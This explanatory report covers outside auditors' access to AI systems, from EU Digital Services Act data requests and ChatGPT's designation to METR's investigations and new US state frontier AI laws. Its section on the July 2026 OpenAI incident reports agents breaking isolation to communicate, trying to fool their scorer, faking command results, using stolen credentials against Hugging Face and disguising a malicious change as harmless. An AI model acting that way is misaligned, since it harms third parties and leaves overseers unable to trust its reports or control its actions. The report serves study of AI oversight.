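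In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to provide public data. Such findings don't establish a breach, and companies can respond before the Commission decides. The Commission's May 2026 list of its enforcement on data access included the fine against X and binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, but no final decision on Meta or TikTok.

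All of these cases concern public data. The Commission is also responsible for enforcing vetted access, but a coordinator must issue a reasoned request before the Commission can punish a company for ignoring it.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that it is the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but ChatGPT can search the web, and its search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

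OpenAI has until January 2027, four months after it was notified of ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act, to comply with the extra duties that designation brings, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Researchers can then request data from OpenAI under Article 40, and the company will have to commission yearly audits.

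It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary chats. A user might ask ChatGPT whether to put their savings into a particular fund. If ChatGPT searches the web and cites what it finds, the answer comes from the search function, which the designation clearly covers. If it answers from what the model learned in training, OpenAI could say that no search took place. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to separate the service's functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages.

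Ordinary chats could also be included, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, because the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function could be one of these. This reading seems sensible because the same product produces both kinds of answer and users may not notice which kind they received. But the definition of a search engine depends on searching websites, so OpenAI would have a serious counterargument. A coordinator or a court will have to settle the question when someone asks for the data.

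The answer matters to the non-profit that wanted 100,000 conversations to measure how often a chatbot gives false financial advice. The DSA's list of risks covers fundamental rights, including consumer protection, so the project could qualify. If the chatbot were ChatGPT, a reasoned request would give OpenAI a lawful basis for sharing the conversations, and OpenAI would no longer choose the safeguards. The non-profit would first have to prove that it was a research organisation, and would probably have to work in a secure environment. If the coordinator excluded ordinary chats, the sample would contain only answers that used web search. Those answers might well be more accurate than the rest, in which case the audit would underestimate how often the chatbot gives false advice.

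The request also couldn't recover conversations that OpenAI had already deleted. A company can object that the data don't exist, and Article 40 doesn't oblige it to keep logs in case a researcher wants them.

The rules on public data will help researchers less with ChatGPT than with a social network such as X, because nearly all of what people write on X is public and most of what they write to ChatGPT is not.

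### What the DSA does not open

The 45-million threshold excludes most systems that outside auditors want to examine. An employer's hiring tool, a hospital's sepsis alarm and a credit-scoring formula can all do serious harm, but none of them is a large online platform or search engine. The DSA is much more useful for studying how LinkedIn or Facebook distributes job advertisements, because both are designated services and discrimination is one of the listed risks. The delegated regulation also lists data on ad targeting among the data researchers can request.

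The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU. A researcher in Brazil can apply, but not to study how Google's summaries affect Brazilian newspapers. A person whom a platform has treated unfairly can't use Article 40 to investigate their own case, though a vetted researcher could study the wider pattern.

Even an eligible researcher may not know what to ask for. Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, but the catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and Weller described those published so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers can request data that a catalogue leaves out, but they have to guess what exists, which makes it harder to describe the data precisely and justify each item. The Irish regulator faulted Goanta and Iamnitchi partly for failing to justify the items they requested. AlgorithmWatch could be fairly sure that Google counts clicks,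 but it would be much harder to guess which internal scores determine when an AI Overview appears.

The law also never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies exploit this by treating the word as meaning only ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Researchers who study how people talk to each other need the text of those exchanges. The delegated regulation supports a broader reading, since its examples of data include individual users' histories, comments, the results of product experiments, and records of changes to moderation systems. Companies may still contest each request for more than numbers.

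Neither training data nor model weights are among those examples, but the list is open-ended. A researcher could ask for part of ChatGPT's training data to find out why it cites some newspapers more than others. The researcher would have to convince the coordinator that studying ChatGPT's answers was not enough, and OpenAI could ask for changes to the request to protect its trade secrets. A company that thinks "data" means tables of totals is unlikely to agree that it includes model weights.

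## Access to frontier AI models by agreement with the developer

Auditors who want to study a model's weights or training data, or a model that a company uses only internally, usually have to negotiate with the developer. The best-documented agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a few companies build.

### Structured access

Most leading developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) accept that this helps to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading but point out that it also makes outside research harder. They propose structured access, in which a developer gives each researcher only the access their project needs. They recommend that developers build research APIs, connections to a model that offer more than the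 commercial version does.

Under such a scheme, one researcher might get permission to read a model's activations and another to train the model further, both on the developer's servers. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, adds that outsiders could study how a model's behaviour changes during training. Someone still has to decide which permissions each project should get. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a programme with an independent mediator, whose role would be similar to that of the Digital Services Coordinators.

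The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* describes what auditors should see at each of its four levels of assurance. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Data and documents | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions, with reasoning text and word probabilities; some safety filters can be switched off | Limited internal information about one system; the company's own statements about training | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
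| 2 | Grey-box access | Subsets of the training data, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more |
| 3 | White-box access to all models | Training data, detailed logs, internal messages about safety | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| 4 | The same, with checks on the hardware | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

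An auditor who wants to know whether a model's bias comes from its training data needs at least level 2. No level specifically lists users' conversations, but level 3 presumably covers them because it includes the authority to examine any system. The paper described level 3 as not yet feasible, so an auditor studying how a chatbot advises real users would have to negotiate separately for logs of those conversations.

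Deeper access also means an auditor could leak more information. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find the same problem with a company's own internal auditors. Technical material such as code and logs makes for a better audit than policies and organisation charts, but giving auditors access to it increases the security risk.

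*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors view sensitive material on company premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts of it. The auditors would sign confidentiality agreements and could be liable for breaches. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The paper also recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would penalize a company for refusing access, but only if it had already agreed to an audit.

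At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those with more usually worked under confidential contracts. An investigation of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is unusually informative because the investigators published its main terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and many of them looked for ways to fool the program they thought would score their work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

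Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined what had happened. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work at its offices that evening. The work was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

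The agreement listed seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The agreement also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes.

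METR had recently asked for much more in a published proposal for investigating serious incidents. The left column follows The Decoder's summary in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model that made up the rest |
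| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The day before the agreement, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just hacked another company, but it meant that the investigators could only read records of what the model had done. They could not change its instructions to see whether it would attack again, which a supervised test on an isolated computer might have shown.

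The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on its staff to find the relevant records. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted gaps in this set, OpenAI provided a partly overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. On the third visit they also discovered that "PHASEONE", a word in many messages, was an agent's name and not, as they had thought, a stage in one of the agents' projects.

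To check for missing records, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that they had only a little over 90% of the activity itself because parts of many transcripts were missing. Other auditors could use this method when two sets of records describe the same events, provided the company hasn't removed the same events from both.

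OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the work. It cited intellectual property in limiting the report to thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others in the public version. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. According to the investigators, the public report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

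The limit on quotations had a plausible commercial purpose, because a rival might learn something about a model's training from its raw reasoning. But several of the seven questions were about why the agents acted as they did, and readers can't check a paraphrase of the reasoning against the original.

The stated restrictions came from the agreement. None relied on privacy law, and trade secret law did not require them. OpenAI cited commercial secrecy as its reason for limiting quotations. Privacy would have been a weak reason for most of the restrictions, because the transcripts recorded agents taking a test, not customers asking for advice. Privacy measures such as removing names or adding noise would not have given the investigators more dates, more questions or access to the internal model.

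### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics said that the investigation's team was too small, its questions were too narrow, and the dates it covered left out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which may have been the more alarming part of what happened. Some argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the same people next time. Goyal and colleagues, whose experiment compared levels of access, cite the investigation's limits as evidence that auditors' authority remains unresolved.

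Another objection was that the investigators analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They had little choice in the time available, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR acknowledges that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case of Sol lying, but could not rule it out. More time on site would have let people check more of Sol's work.

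METR defends the access as an "excellent precedent". It says OpenAI answered questions openly, supplied more data on request and brought in outsiders before finishing its own investigation. METR also worried that a harsher approach might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It admits that this concern affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but stands by its conclusions.

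OpenAI had too much control for the report to count as a full account of the incident, as the critics argue, but the report still includes damaging findings. It says that the agents joined the attack although they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, and that at least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had faked. OpenAI might not have volunteered either finding in such detail. The report sets a better precedent than no outside investigation would have, but another company could now cite it to justify offering six days and choosing the dates.

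Some critics would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. An investigator with that kind of legal power could publish an unwelcome report without worrying that it might lose access to the next incident.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make the deployment hard to stop.

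The choice of internal models matters because companies use some models for months before releasing them and never release others. An outsider with a public account can't test unreleased models.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which of its non-public information METR could use in the public report. No company had a right to approve the public report as a whole. METR calls this an improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some reports for approval. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

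The agreements also let any company withdraw, without METR disclosing it, at any point before the company had approved the use of its information. This could seriously bias such a report. Suppose ten companies take part and three have poor safeguards. If two of those three leave, readers will see one weak company among eight and won't know that anyone has left. METR understandably allowed this to get companies to take part in a first attempt, but a regular assessment should at least name those that withdraw.

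METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which is ordinary caution. Its efforts to avoid comparing companies are harder to justify, because a regulator or business customer would want to know which company monitored its agents least.

### How well auditors keep secrets

In February, METR (2026) described its precautions against leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see that model's outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns them about forecasting on prediction markets, where a bet could reveal what they know.

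Even so, METR had two security incidents in the following three months, and described them in August (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server when a fault in an AI-written app disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use large amounts of computing, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill.

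In early May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive data. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never discovered it, although they had probed that part of the system. METR had taken the service offline when it learned of the attack, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

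The barriers inside METR worked in March because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. In May they partly failed, and METR was lucky that the person who found the bug was honest. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications to a separate system and set up alerts for unusual spending.

Developers also make security mistakes, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. An auditor who works at the developer's offices and stores nothing elsewhere also adds much less risk than one who takes records away. The danger of leaks is therefore a good reason to ask auditors to work on site, but not to limit them to six days or seven questions.

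### What the developer still controls

A contract could give an auditor a fixed term, access to each new model and a right to publish. But the developer has to agree, and it usually loses little by refusing.

METR's policy is to take no payment from companies for these assessments, which removes one conflict of interest. However, METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. The OpenAI investigation alone used about $400,000 of free credits, which few non-profits could easily have paid for. A reader commented under the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation.

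Audits also go out of date. Companies often update their systems without giving evaluators access to test the new version, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. As of May, METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. It needs the companies' agreement each time, and a company whose safeguards have worsened has the most reason to decline.

Confidentiality can also limit what auditors say after an audit. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. If a company makes a misleading public claim and only confidential information disproves it, auditors who know this may have to keep quiet. A contract could make an exception for serious dangers, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as a serious danger before knowing what the auditor would find.

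### What the new state laws change

Three US states have passed frontier AI laws that limit some of this discretion. Their strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The comparison below draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

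| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
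| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and New York require developers of frontier AI models to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer can meet this requirement by describing its own policy, and neither law gives outside auditors any right of access. Auditors can compare the published documents with a model's behaviour, but developers may redact those documents to protect trade secrets and security.

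The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes much further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The act has no provision on whether free computing credits count as a financial interest.

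The developer still chooses the auditor and can impose strict security rules, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. Anthropic imposed similar rules when it let opposing lawyers inspect its training data. Such rules protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer later disputed. The act also provides no quick way to settle disagreements about which materials are necessary.

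Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has a legal duty to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. OpenAI had no such duty in the Hugging Face investigation. The developer also can't leave the process without saying so.

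State officials also receive the redacted version. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The act does exempt full reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. But officials can't routinely compare the two versions, so they may struggle to tell whether a developer has redacted too much.

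The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's main requirements, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. This is narrower than judging whether the developer's models are safe. The act focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so an audit under it would not test whether a hiring tool discriminates or how often a chatbot gives false financial advice. Because the act is a foreign statute, it creates no legal obligation under the GDPR to share European users' conversations.

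It is unclear how much these laws would reveal about another incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues report that the attack did not trigger California's reporting duty, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The Illinois definition includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could dispute whether either condition was met. The yearly audit might reveal more, because the safety framework must cover how the developer responds to critical incidents and to risks from internal use. An auditor could argue that checking this requires the agents' transcripts.

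Refusing to arrange an audit would cost a developer up to $1 million the first time, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that the requirement covers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so an auditor who gets too little access can't sue under it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points to employees as another possible source of information, since large developers must let those whose jobs cover safety incidents report concerns anonymously within the company. The act also protects these employees from retaliation if they tell state officials about a violation, which could include hiding records from the auditor.

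A developer may be able to follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois rules, but only if that standard requires a substantially equivalent outside audit. Congress could still override the state law and put nothing similar in its place.
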